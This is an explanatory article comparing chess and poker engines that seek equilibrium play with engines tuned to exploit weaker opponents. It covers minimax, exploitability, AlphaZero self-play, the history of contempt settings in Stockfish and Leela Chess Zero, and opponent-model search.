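# Game engines tuned to beat human opponents compared with engines that seek equilibrium play

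## What equilibrium play guarantees and what it gives up

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. The best chess engines have long been stronger than any human, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most strong engines look for the move that holds up best against the opponent's strongest reply. This is cautious, because people often miss that reply, and an engine built to profit from their mistakes can win games that a cautious one would draw or lose. Some of these engines play with a handicap, such as a missing knight or queen, so they have to win from positions that would be hopeless against correct play.

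Comparing these two kinds of engine takes a few terms from game theory.

### Value, best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' results always add up to zero. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A strategy gives a probability for each legal move in every situation that can arise. We write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the average result of a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$, so the opponent's average result is $-u(\sigma,\tau)$.

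If the player knew $\tau$, the problem would be simple. The best response to $\tau$ is the strategy that scores most against it:

$$BR(\tau) = \arg\max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Usually the player does not know $\tau$. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates the difficulty with two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The other wins a rook against almost every reply, but one reply wins the opponent a queen. A cautious player takes the pawn. Applying the same caution to whole strategies, by judging each on its worst case and keeping the best, gives the minimax value:

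$$v^* = \max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

The left-hand expression is the highest payoff the player can guarantee even if the opponent knows the player's strategy in advance. The right-hand expression is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit the player. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal.

An equilibrium strategy is one that secures $v^*$. The name comes from Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither player gains by switching alone. In two-player zero-sum games, both definitions give the same strategies. A player who follows one and alternates sides cannot lose on average to any opponent.

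Nothing here promises a profit. Schmid points out that an equilibrium strategy may fail to punish even a very poor opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measure what is on offer against a fixed opponent as

$$g(\tau) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau) - v^*$$

An equilibrium strategy can leave up to this much uncollected. Its counterpart on the risk side is exploitability, the amount that a perfectly informed opponent could gain against one's own strategy, beyond the game's value:

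$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

For an equilibrium strategy this is zero. (Some authors, Schmid among them, average the figure over both players.)

Exploitability is a harsh measure. As Schmid observes, it rates a strong chess program that loses to one clever line no higher than a program that always resigns. But scores against a fixed set of opponents can mislead too. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in games with hidden information, such scores can reward brittle programs that exploit one opponent's quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. Both objections seem right, and which matters more depends on which opponents the program will face.

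### A biased opponent in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the minimax value is 0. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. If the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 − ¼ × 1 = 0.25 a game on average.

| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
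|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +0.17 | −0.33 |

Uniform play wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent chooses, so on average it cannot lose, but it also gains nothing from the opponent's preference for rock. Always playing paper is the best response to that preference, but an opponent who adapts and switches to scissors then wins every game. The strategy in the last row of the table is a compromise that starts from uniform play and moves all the weight from scissors to paper. It keeps two thirds of the expected gain from always playing paper, with a third of the worst-case loss. Poker researchers have a general method for finding such compromises, called the restricted Nash response.

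All of this assumes that the player knows the proportions. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, describes the usual way of estimating them, which is to count the opponent's past choices. But counting ignores their order. An opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order plays each equally often, yet anyone who spots the pattern can win every game from then on.

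Ganzfried analysed records of 500 people who each played 50 rounds against a computer. At the 5% significance level, 36 of them failed a test of whether they made each choice equally often, when about 25 would be expected to fail by chance. A total of 210 failed a test of whether their choices came in random order. Fifty rounds are too few to catch a mild bias in the frequencies, so the contrast may be somewhat overstated. Still, a model that used only the percentages of the three choices would have missed most of what was predictable about these players.

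### Search, self-play and the opponent inside the program

Nobody can write down a full strategy for chess, so an engine works out its moves during the game. The textbook method, the minimax algorithm, starts from finished games and works backwards, passing back the highest value among the available moves on the player's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. The tree of possible moves is far too large to search in full, so the engine looks only some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it. Looking one move ahead would be enough if the estimates were perfect, but when they aren't, a deeper search usually helps, although no theorem guarantees it.

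*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move, and a value $v$, a forecast of the result. A tree search uses both to simulate many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a good average value for the side to move. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. Because the search chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, visits accumulate on the opponent's best replies, and the average value of a line moves towards its minimax value. When the search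 ends, the engine plays a move that was visited often.

The network learns by self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, and records the proportions in which the search visited the moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's policy towards the policy produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets for the next round.

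If self-play reaches a point where neither copy can improve against the other, each copy's strategy is a best response to the other's, which is the definition of an equilibrium. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but that it can cycle in poker. The convergence claim needs a condition, because Schmid constructs a tiny game with no hidden information in which two players, each always answering the other's last strategy with a best response, cycle forever. The cycle disappears if the responses have to be sound in every position, including those the current opponent would never allow.

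In *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) proved convergence for a scheme modelled on AlphaZero's predecessor. It uses tree search but replaces the neural network with a simple nearest-neighbour method. Their bound on the number of steps grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d+4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. With only ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 16,000. For a game the size of chess, the bound is therefore no use for estimating how close training gets to equilibrium.

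In small solved games, an engine's moves can be checked against perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Connect Four and compared it with a perfect solver. The agent matched the solver on 78.5% of moves and made at least one error in each of its 60 games. Some of the mismatches may have changed only the length of the game, because the solver scores quick wins above slow ones, but in the paper's sample game the position swings between won, drawn and lost. In large games, nobody can compute exploitability exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program to find weaknesses in a fixed opponent, and it learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. Engines of this type therefore only approximate equilibrium play and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

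AlphaZero differs from engines aimed at people in its model of the opponent. It used no human games in training, and its search assumes the opponent will play as the program itself would. A trap that nearly every person would fall into therefore adds nothing to a move's value if the program would avoid it.

### Why exploitation in chess is different from exploitation in poker

In games with hidden information, such as poker, or simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy often has to randomise in particular proportions. Exploiting an opponent means shifting those proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, which has only one equilibrium, an alert opponent can exploit any shift.

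In perfect-information games such as chess and Go, both players see the whole position, and an equilibrium strategy without randomness always exists. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, and often several moves preserve that result. Chess is probably a draw from the starting position, a belief that Silver and colleagues repeat. If so, all first moves that keep the draw are equally good by the minimax standard, even if Black can hold the draw with natural moves after one but needs a long series of exact moves after another.

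Chess moves with the same minimax value can differ in how hard they are for a human to answer. Exploitation in chess means choosing among moves by that difficulty. As long as the engine chooses only moves that preserve the minimax value, it keeps its guaranteed result and gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. But a real engine can only estimate those values, so it cannot tell exactly which moves preserve the guarantee, and a more difficult move often carries some real risk. Engines that use contempt, a setting that makes them treat the opponent as weaker than themselves, take on part of that risk to avoid draws.

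### Positions that are already lost

In a lost position, every legal move has a minimax value of −1. All of them are optimal, as is resigning, so the minimax value can't be used to choose between them.

In an odds game with a large handicap, such as a missing queen, the stronger player is presumably lost from the first move. Minimax therefore gives the same value to a move that sets the opponent a difficult problem and a move that trades off the remaining pieces. A working engine will still rank the moves because its estimates differ a little, say −0.95 for one and −0.97 for another. But those estimates are for games against an opponent who plays as well as the engine does. The choice hardly matters against that opponent, though it can matter against a weaker one.

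Chess endgames isolate the problem because complete tables of perfect play exist for positions with few pieces. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* revisits two games between the grandmaster Walter Browne and Belle, Ken Thompson's chess machine. Browne had a queen against Belle's rook, which is normally a win, and Belle defended with the full table. Both games began from positions that take 31 moves to win against the best defence. The rules allow a draw claim after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. In the first game he wasted 27, and Belle claimed the draw. In the second, after much more preparation, he wasted 19 and won on move 50.

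Every move available to Belle in the second game lost, so it had to choose between them by something other than minimax value. It chose the move with the greatest distance, the number of moves until the attacker wins the rook or gives mate. When several moves tied, it apparently picked one at random. Haworth breaks the ties with a model of a fallible attacker, who moves to a position at distance $a$ with a probability proportional to $a^{-c}$. At $c = 0$ the attacker moves at random, and as $c$ grows the attacker's play approaches perfection.

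The best defence depends on $c$. In one position from the second game, one rook move is better against weak attackers and another is better against anyone with $c$ above about 6.3. Haworth shows how Belle could have estimated Browne's $c$ during play. It would start by treating several values as equally likely, then reweight them after each of Browne's moves by how probable each value made that move. Belle had to break four ties in the second game and chose the better move in only one. Haworth estimates that the better choices would have gained about 0.3 of a move. That is a tiny gain, but Browne had no moves to spare, so it might have been enough for a second draw.

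### More players, or shared interests

The guarantee holds for two players whose interests are directly opposed. It does not generally hold when there are more players, or when both players can gain or lose together. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken as an example, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, each gets −10.

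In Chicken, a driver who always swerves gets at least −1. The game also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves 90% of the time. A driver who follows it against someone who always goes straight averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, which is worse than always swerving. In each of two other equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If both drivers pick the equilibrium that favours them, they crash, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. In a game such as Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate and form alliances, a program needs some idea of what the others will do before it can judge any strategy safe.

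## Contempt: changing what a draw is worth

The simplest way to make an engine play for a win is to lower the score it gives to a draw. Suppose an engine can repeat the position, which draws at once, or play on with a forecast of 20% wins, 50% draws and 30% losses. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw $d$, repeating is worth $d$ and playing on is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.5d + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.5d - 0.1$$

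With $d = 0$, playing on is worth −0.1, so the engine repeats. Once $d$ falls below −0.2, playing on is worth more than repeating. At $d = -0.3$, for example, playing on is worth −0.25 and repeating is worth −0.3.

The tournament still scores a draw in the usual way, so by its own forecast the engine gives up 0.1 a game by playing on. That makes sense only if the forecast is too pessimistic for the actual opponent. If the opponent is weak enough that the engine wins 30% of games and loses 20%, playing on gains 0.1 a game. The draw score is the same against both opponents, so the person who sets it has to guess which kind the engine will face. Programmers call this setting contempt. Positive contempt makes an engine avoid draws, and negative contempt makes it seek them, which is useful against a stronger opponent.

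### Stockfish, from 2012 to 2021

Stockfish is an open-source engine that has dominated computer chess tournaments for years. Its developers attach a message to every code change, and these messages form a fairly complete history of its contempt setting.

The first version was the draw score just described, which Costalba (2012) called "very crude and very basic" in *Add experimental contempt factor*. When the search reached a draw by repetition or the 50-move rule, it returned a negative score instead of zero. The user set the size of the penalty in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the default was zero. Eight days later, in *Scale contempt factor to zero at endgame*, Costalba (2012) made the penalty shrink as the game went on because it seemed to do harm in endgames.

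This version still gave a score of about zero to endgames that neither side could realistically win but in which no position had yet repeated. The scoring therefore did not discourage the engine from trading pieces to reach such an endgame.

Nicolet (2017) set out to fix this in *A better contempt implementation for Stockfish*, after watching rival engines in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running computer tournament. In slightly worse positions, the strongest of them stayed in a complicated middlegame, even at some risk, rather than simplify into a drawn endgame.

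The redesign still scored a repetition as zero. It relied on Stockfish's evaluation at the time, which gave each position a middlegame score and an endgame score and averaged them according to how much material was left. In a reply to Birchfield (2021) in the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, a programmer who posts as syzygy explained that contempt added a bonus to both scores, twice as large for the middlegame as for the endgame.

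If the middlegame bonus is 24 centipawns, the endgame bonus is 12. A middlegame in which Stockfish is 10 centipawns worse then scores +14, while a level endgame scores +12 and a repetition scores 0. The engine therefore stays in the slightly worse middlegame, where a weaker opponent has more chances to make mistakes.

The team tested this against Stockfish 7, an older version, over 20,000 games. The existing program was 121 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, and the new one with contempt at 40 was 154 points stronger. On the Elo scale, the gap between two players predicts their score, and these gaps correspond to about 67% and 71% of the points. Contempt therefore added about four percentage points, even though the setting reflected nothing about Stockfish 7 except that it was weaker. The opponent was a closely related engine, so the test doesn't measure the gain against people.

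Choosing a default was harder, because people used Stockfish for tournaments, opening preparation and analysis as well as for beating weaker players. *Contempt 20* (Nicolet, 2018) set it at 20 centipawns in January 2018. Against Stockfish 7, the gain kept growing up to 40, the highest value mentioned, but the team also required that contempt not worsen results against the current version. Values of 10, 15 and 20 passed that test and 25 failed. The test limits risk in practice, but it is much weaker than the minimax guarantee, because a copy of Stockfish does not specifically target the weaknesses that contempt creates.

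Users noticed a side effect straight away. In the forum thread *New Stockfish contempt*, the user Jouni reported that a January 2018 build rated Black slightly better after 1.e4, White's most common first move. The contempt bonus went to Black because it was Black's turn. Another user advised setting contempt to zero for analysis.

In February Cardanobile (2018), in *Introduce dynamic contempt*, made part of the setting depend on the current evaluation:

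$$\text{contempt} = x + y \times \text{eval}$$

The static part, $x$, was 18 centipawns. The dynamic part ranged from −20 when Stockfish was two or more pawns behind to +20 when it was two or more pawns ahead, so the total ranged from −2 to 38. In the slower of two tests against the previous version of Stockfish, the version with this change won 2,896 games, lost 2,705 and drew 10,869. Because the two versions were nearly identical, the gain cannot have come from playing a weaker opponent. Despite its name, dynamic contempt was a small general improvement to the engine and used no information about the opponent.

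Raising the static part of contempt, by contrast, mostly turned draws into decisive games, which split almost evenly between wins and losses. *Change default contempt from 21 to 24 centipawns* (Vizvezdenec, November 2018) compared the two values in matches of 40,000 games each against Stockfish 9. The higher value brought 272 more wins, 212 more losses and 484 fewer draws. The difference in rating was well within the margin of error.

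Meanwhile, chess programmers were replacing hand-written evaluations with NNUE networks, small neural networks fast enough for an ordinary search, and Stockfish adopted one in 2020. In June 2021, *Remove the Contempt UCI option* (Nicolet, 2021) removed the static contempt setting but kept the dynamic part under the name "trend". Nicolet wrote that the team had tried hard to make contempt work with the network "but nothing really worked", and told users who wanted the old option to download a version from July 2020.

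It is unclear why the attempts failed. A network of this kind produces one number instead of separate middlegame and endgame scores. In Birchfield's thread, the user syzygy first thought this made Stockfish's method unusable, but later withdrew the objection because a programmer could add a bonus that shrinks as pieces leave the board. Someone had apparently tried that without a clear effect. Other users pointed out that Komodo Dragon, a commercial rival, had both a neural evaluation and working contempt, so the failure probably had more to do with Stockfish's design than with neural evaluation in general.

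Stockfish does not seem to have restored the option. Its announcement of version 18, released in 2026, describes new network inputs and a refined search but no contempt setting. Work on contempt has continued in engines that use AlphaZero-style tree search. One of these is Monty, which its developers describe in Lib.rs' *montyformat* (2025) as the state of the art for contempt analysis on ordinary processors.

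### Leela Chess Zero's rescaled forecasts

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is an open-source engine that learns from self-play by AlphaZero's method. AlphaZero's network predicted a single number, the expected result, but since 2019 Leela's has predicted the separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, written $W$, $D$ and $L$.

Separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss distinguish positions that a single score treats as equal. A position with a 5% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing has an expected result of zero, and so does one with a 35% chance of each. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives examples from real games, including a "dead draw" whose forecasts were flat from early on.

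The Leela Chess Zero team first implemented contempt in 2020 as a simple draw score. The team's 2023 post, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, reports that this was disappointing because it had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. It also did poorly in Armageddon chess, where a draw counts as a loss for White, because White rarely wins games between strong engines. The new method keeps the value of a draw at zero and changes the predicted chances of each result, based on a rating gap between the players that Leela takes as input.

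The calculation starts by turning $W$ and $L$ into two other quantities:

$$s = \frac{2}{\ln(1/W - 1) + \ln(1/L - 1)} \qquad \mu = \frac{\ln(1/L - 1) - \ln(1/W - 1)}{\ln(1/L - 1) + \ln(1/W - 1)}$$

The first, $s$, measures how open the result is, and $\mu$ measures which side stands better, with 0 meaning level. Together they carry the same information as $W$, $D$ and $L$. Contempt then moves $\mu$ in favour of the supposedly stronger player:

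$$\mu' = \mu + s^2\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is a number that grows with the rating gap. Finally Leela converts back to probabilities:

$$W' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-\mu')/s'}} \qquad L' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1+\mu')/s'}}$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a draw. The new spread, $s'$, is $s$ times a factor that depends on the players' strength. The factor is larger for weaker players because they make more mistakes and draw less.

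The important part is $s^2$, which makes the same rating gap count for more in open positions than in quiet ones. *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, a post by ChessEngineLab on the chess site Lichess, credits a Leela developer with the expression and uses it to measure sharpness, meaning how easily either side can go wrong. A position from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave scores 1.8, while a much quieter position scores 0.14, although Stockfish evaluates both at about −0.5.

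The expression comes from a standard rating model that includes draws. Another TalkChess thread, *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, derives it from that model and shows that it ranks positions in the same order as $WL/D$, so a position is sharp when wins and losses are both likely and draws are rare.

Applying the formulas with $\Delta = 0.3$ and the spread left alone gives the following:

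| Position | Before: win / draw / loss | After: win / draw / loss | Change in expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% / 90% / 5% | 5.5% / 90% / 4.5% | +0.01 |
| Sharp | 35% / 30% / 35% | 47% / 28% / 25% | +0.22 |

Before the change, the engine would have rated these two positions equally, but now it prefers the sharp one. The same $\Delta$ brings the 20/50/30 position from the start of this section almost exactly level, with wins and losses at about 25% each, so any larger rating gap makes the engine decline the repetition. A draw score would have led to the same move, but Leela's number is a prediction of results, so anyone can check it against real games between players with that rating gap.

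### The settings

Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the inputs. `Contempt` is the rating advantage in Elo points. The user can enter it directly, set different values for named opponents, or let the program running the match supply it. `WDLCalibrationElo` is the rating of Leela's side and controls how much the draw rate falls. `WDLDrawRateReference`, the baseline for the rescaling, is the draw rate that the network forecasts at the start of a game, about 58% for the strong networks of 2023.

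A Lichess post, *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, shows the effects of the two rating inputs separately on a 2023 game in which Magnus Carlsen played Black against Vidit Gujrathi. Setting the calibration to 2,800 reduced the forecast chance of a draw through most of the game. Adding a contempt of 100 for Black then raised Black's forecast chance of winning and lowered White's, but hardly changed the overall shape of the graph.

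Two other settings are easy to confuse. `WDLEvalObjectivity` affects only the score that Leela displays. At 0, Leela displays the rescaled value that the search uses, and at 1 it displays an estimate of what the position is worth without contempt. `WDLContemptAttenuation` changes how Leela plays, because it multiplies the rating gap. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes entering a gap of 400 with an attenuation of 0.5 and learning from a Leela developer that this amounted to a gap of 200. For preparing openings, the Leela Chess Zero project recommends 0.5 as a compromise between realistic and objective judgement, and warns that higher values gradually lead to overplaying.

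The team also suggested values for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives the revised values for a program that plays without a knight against anyone on the site:

| Setting | Knight odds, 2023 | Knight odds, revised |
|---|---|---|
| `WDLCalibrationElo` | 2700 | 3300 |
| `Contempt` | 250 | 450 |
| Implied rating of the opponent | 2450 | 2850 |
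| `WDLEvalObjectivity` | 0 | 0 |

An opponent rated 2,850 would be among the best human players in the world, and few people who play the program are that strong. The developers seem to have adjusted the numbers until the play looked good, rather than estimated anyone's strength. The two columns are also not quite comparable. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, between them the team brought the internal rating model closer to human ratings and fixed a bug that had made contempt too weak with some networks.

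With the 2023 settings, Leela played reasonably well even when it started without a rook and a knight, but badly when it started without a bishop. The developers later trained networks specifically for odds games.

### Why contempt needs a long search

Contempt rescales the network's forecasts but does not change its policy, which determines which moves the search examines first. A rating model predicts results but provides no comparable formula for which moves become more attractive against a weaker player.

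At each step the search follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ its policy probability, $n$ the number of visits to the move and $N$ the number of visits to all the moves together. The constant $c$ is 1.75 by default. A move with no visits yet has no average, so Leela gives it a provisional value 0.33 below that of the current position.

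Suppose contempt would make a gambit the best move, but the policy gives it a probability of only 1%. The second term has to make up the missing 0.33 before the search tries the gambit, which takes roughly 500 visits with these defaults. The search then has to find the follow-up moves, which may also have low probabilities. In a short search, Leela mostly plays the moves its policy rates as most probable, and that policy comes from games between equal players. The Leela Chess Zero project therefore recommends searching at least 10,000 positions per move.

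With enough searching, contempt can have a striking effect. In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, the grandmaster Sadler (2024) asked Leela for ideas against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower. Leela suggested pushing the g-pawn two squares on move five of the Semi-Slav, a solid and heavily studied opening. Sadler found that Stockfish and Komodo did not favour such ideas. When made to continue from one, they played towards a worse endgame that they could still hold.

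### When the rating gap is too large

Contempt can also make an engine play unsound moves. In January 2023, Leela lost a TCEC game to Cheese, a far weaker engine, while using an early version of its contempt method. According to *Cheese*, a thread about the game by Plutie (2023), the rating gap was 660 points, and Leela applied 60% of it. Leela's rescaled forecast was an 80% chance of winning when the prepared opening moves ended, and still 80% after several unsound sacrifices. When losing a piece doesn't lower the forecast, the search doesn't favor moves that keep it.

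The developers capped the gap at 420 points. In the same thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller objected that the problem was more fundamental, because contempt should keep the game complicated and never favour giving material away. For odds games, the team set the revised knight-odds value at 450, above the old cap, and the settings published with it allow up to 2,000.

Low ratings also caused problems. When a reader of Sadler's instructions set Leela's own rating to 1,800 and then 2,200, the engine moved its king up the board in the opening. A bug that doubled the contempt for ratings below 2,800 may have contributed.

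### What contempt contains about the opponent

Stockfish's static contempt assumed only that the opponent was weaker, and its default came from tests against other versions of Stockfish. Leela's method uses two ratings, which the user or the tournament software supplies, and a general model of how ratings relate to results, so it treats all opponents with the same rating alike. Sadler notes that the method assumes wilder play is better against weaker opponents, when that depends on what each player is good at. A sharp gambit is the wrong choice against a 2,300-rated player who calculates brilliantly but plays endgames badly.

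Even with contempt, Leela, like AlphaZero, assumes that the opponent will play the best reply the search can find, though it now judges replies by the rescaled forecasts. The search therefore makes no allowance for the opponent's mistakes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search itself to address this.

The forecasts are also limited because they come from self-play. A position counts as sharp only if Leela's own games from similar positions tend to be decisive, but people find other things hard. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* looks at a rapid game from 2010 in which Carlsen, playing Black, reached a level rook endgame against Ruslan Ponomariov. Ponomariov defended under pressure for a long time, then erred in a position with only one drawing move. For most of that endgame, Leela's forecasts showed little sign of danger, probably because the draw is simple for an engine. A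 high contempt setting would have changed them very little, since the rescaling has the least effect on positions that look like safe draws.

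## Searching with an opponent who makes mistakes

Suppose an engine in a bad position can choose between two moves. Move A wins 10% of the time whatever the opponent replies. Move B wins 2% of the time after the best reply and 60% after a natural mistake. A search that assumes the best reply values B at 2% and chooses A. Contempt changes the percentages, but the search still assumes the best reply to B.

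If the opponent makes the mistake with probability $e$, B wins with probability

$$0.02(1-e) + 0.60e = 0.02 + 0.58e$$

This is more than 10% once $e$ is above about 14%, so B is the better move against anyone who goes wrong at least one time in seven. If the opponent never goes wrong, B is eight percentage points worse. Estimating $e$ is hard because the engine needs such a number for every reply in every position it searches.

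### One number for fallibility

In *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on searching with opponent models, Donkers (2003) traces the idea back to 1970, when Slagle and Dixon tested a search that gave a bonus to positions in which a player has several good moves instead of one. In the board game kalah, it beat ordinary search by an average of 0.21 stones, while searching one ply (one player's move) deeper gained 1.61. Modelling an opponent also takes computing time that could be used to search deeper instead.

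Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, gave the opponent's mistakes explicit probabilities. Their program ranks the replies from best to worst by its own judgement, and the opponent chooses the reply with rank $r$ with probability

$$\Pr(r) = \frac{(1-P_s)^{r-1}P_s}{\sum_j (1-P_s)^{j-1}P_s}$$

The user sets $P_s$, the opponent's playing strength. At $P_s = 1$ the opponent always finds the best reply, and near 0 it moves almost at random. With three replies and $P_s = 0.7$, the opponent plays the best one with probability 72%, the second-best with 22% and the worst with 6%. On the opponent's turns, the search averages the replies' values, weighted by these probabilities, whereas minimax takes the lowest value. In the opening example, B is the better move when $P_s$ is below 0.84.

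In some situations this gained at least as much as an extra ply of search. Surprisingly, this held even against perfect opponents, who make no mistakes to exploit. A likely reason is that the program's evaluations were rough, so a judgment based on one reply was less reliable than one supported by several.

Donkers finds two flaws in the formula. It does not account for how difficult a position is, so an obvious recapture and a quiet move that only a master would find get the same probability if each ranks first in its position. The program also ranks the replies by values that already include the opponent's later mistakes, so the modelled opponent foresees these mistakes and makes them anyway. Donkers knew of no program that had used the method in practice.

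In the early 1990s Jansen studied the endgame of queen against rook, with a computer using a table of perfect play to defend against a person who could make mistakes. One of his methods chose, among equally good defences, the one that left the smallest share of correct replies. This method needs no information about the person and never weakens the defence. Another estimated the probability of each reply from rules of thumb about chess, and could choose a slightly inferior defence, up to a fixed limit. Jansen found that choosing an inferior defence helps only if the program's predictions are fairly accurate and the opponent makes mistakes neither too rarely nor too often.

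### A complete model of the opponent

In 1993 two groups, Iida and colleagues in Maastricht and Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa, independently developed what both called opponent-model search. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) note in *The M\* Algorithm* that minimax programs use the same strategy against a novice as against an expert. Opponent-model search assumes that the program knows exactly how its opponent evaluates positions.

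The search keeps two values for every position. The first, $v_{op}$, is the ordinary minimax value according to the opponent's evaluation. The second, $v_0$, is the program's own. On its own turn the program takes the move with the highest $v_0$. On the opponent's turn it uses $v_{op}$ to predict the reply $\hat{m}$, and then takes its own value for that reply:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\min_m v_{op}(h+m) \qquad v_0(h) = v_0(h+\hat{m})$$

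Here $h$ is the position and $h+m$ is the position after move $m$. Donkers gives a small example. In the table, both players' estimates measure how good the position is for the program, so the opponent wants a low number.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Program's estimate | Opponent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Best reply | 7 | – |
| Risky | First reply | 8 | 6 |
| Risky | Second reply | 6 | 7 |

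Minimax values the risky move at 6, so it plays the safe one, which is worth 7. Opponent-model search predicts that the opponent will choose the first reply, because the opponent rates it at 6, so it values the risky move at 8 and plays it. If the prediction is wrong, the program gets 6 instead of 7. The possible gain and the risk are both 1 here, and Iida's group proposed choosing moves by the ratio between them.

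A search that predicts the opponent's moves finds a best response to those predictions within the part of the game it covers. The value it calculates is therefore never lower than the minimax value.

Iida's group also studied a version in which the program only has to know the opponent's search depth. It assumes that the opponent uses the same evaluation as the program but searches at least two plies less deeply. In Othello tests, the advantage over ordinary search reached about 4%, but Donkers points out that there were too few games to rule out chance.

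*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) describes a search called $M^*$, in which the model of the opponent includes the opponent's model of the program. That model can contain a further model of the opponent, and so on. The search therefore requires knowledge of how the opponent evaluates positions, how the opponent thinks the program evaluates them, and more at each further level.

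Carmel and Markovitch's tests in checkers used only one level. With a correct model, the program did modestly but significantly better than ordinary search. A wrong model could make it do worse, and the advantage shrank when both players could evaluate more positions per move. They also described a variant that allowed for model errors up to a chosen size and became minimax when that size was large enough, but they reported no experiments with it.

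These searches are also slower. An ordinary search drops a move as soon as it finds one strong reply, but a search that models the opponent can't always do so, because the opponent may not choose that reply.

### Why a correct model can still lose

Opponent-model search can fail when the opponent doesn't play the predicted reply. Donkers found that it can also fail when every prediction is right. Suppose the program rates a position at +5 for itself when it is really worth −3, and the opponent rates it correctly. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent also rates it at +5 and will avoid it, so the error does little harm. Opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will head for the position, so the program chooses a move that allows this, expecting +5.

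Minimax gives a program some protection against its own errors, and modelling the opponent removes that protection. Donkers calls a pair of evaluation functions admissible if they rule out the resulting mistakes, which requires the opponent to share any large overestimate the program makes.

In Donkers's experiments with Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces, the program had the opponent's exact evaluation function. It still did considerably worse than ordinary search in most settings.

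Donkers then removed the program's evaluation errors by using a perfect table for queen against rook, starting from the two positions Browne had played against Belle. Opponent-model search mostly did better than ordinary search from the first position and mostly worse from the second. With 20 games per setting, few of the differences were statistically significant. Games from the second position varied less, which may have left fewer chances to lead the opponent into mistakes. In bao, an East African board game, the method worked when the program could also search deeper, or when it strictly avoided risk.

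Donkers's own method replaces the single model with several types of opponent, each with its own evaluation and a probability. The search predicts the reply $m_i$ of each type $\omega_i$ and averages the program's values for those replies:

$$v_0(h) = \sum_i \Pr(\omega_i)\, v_0(h + m_i)$$

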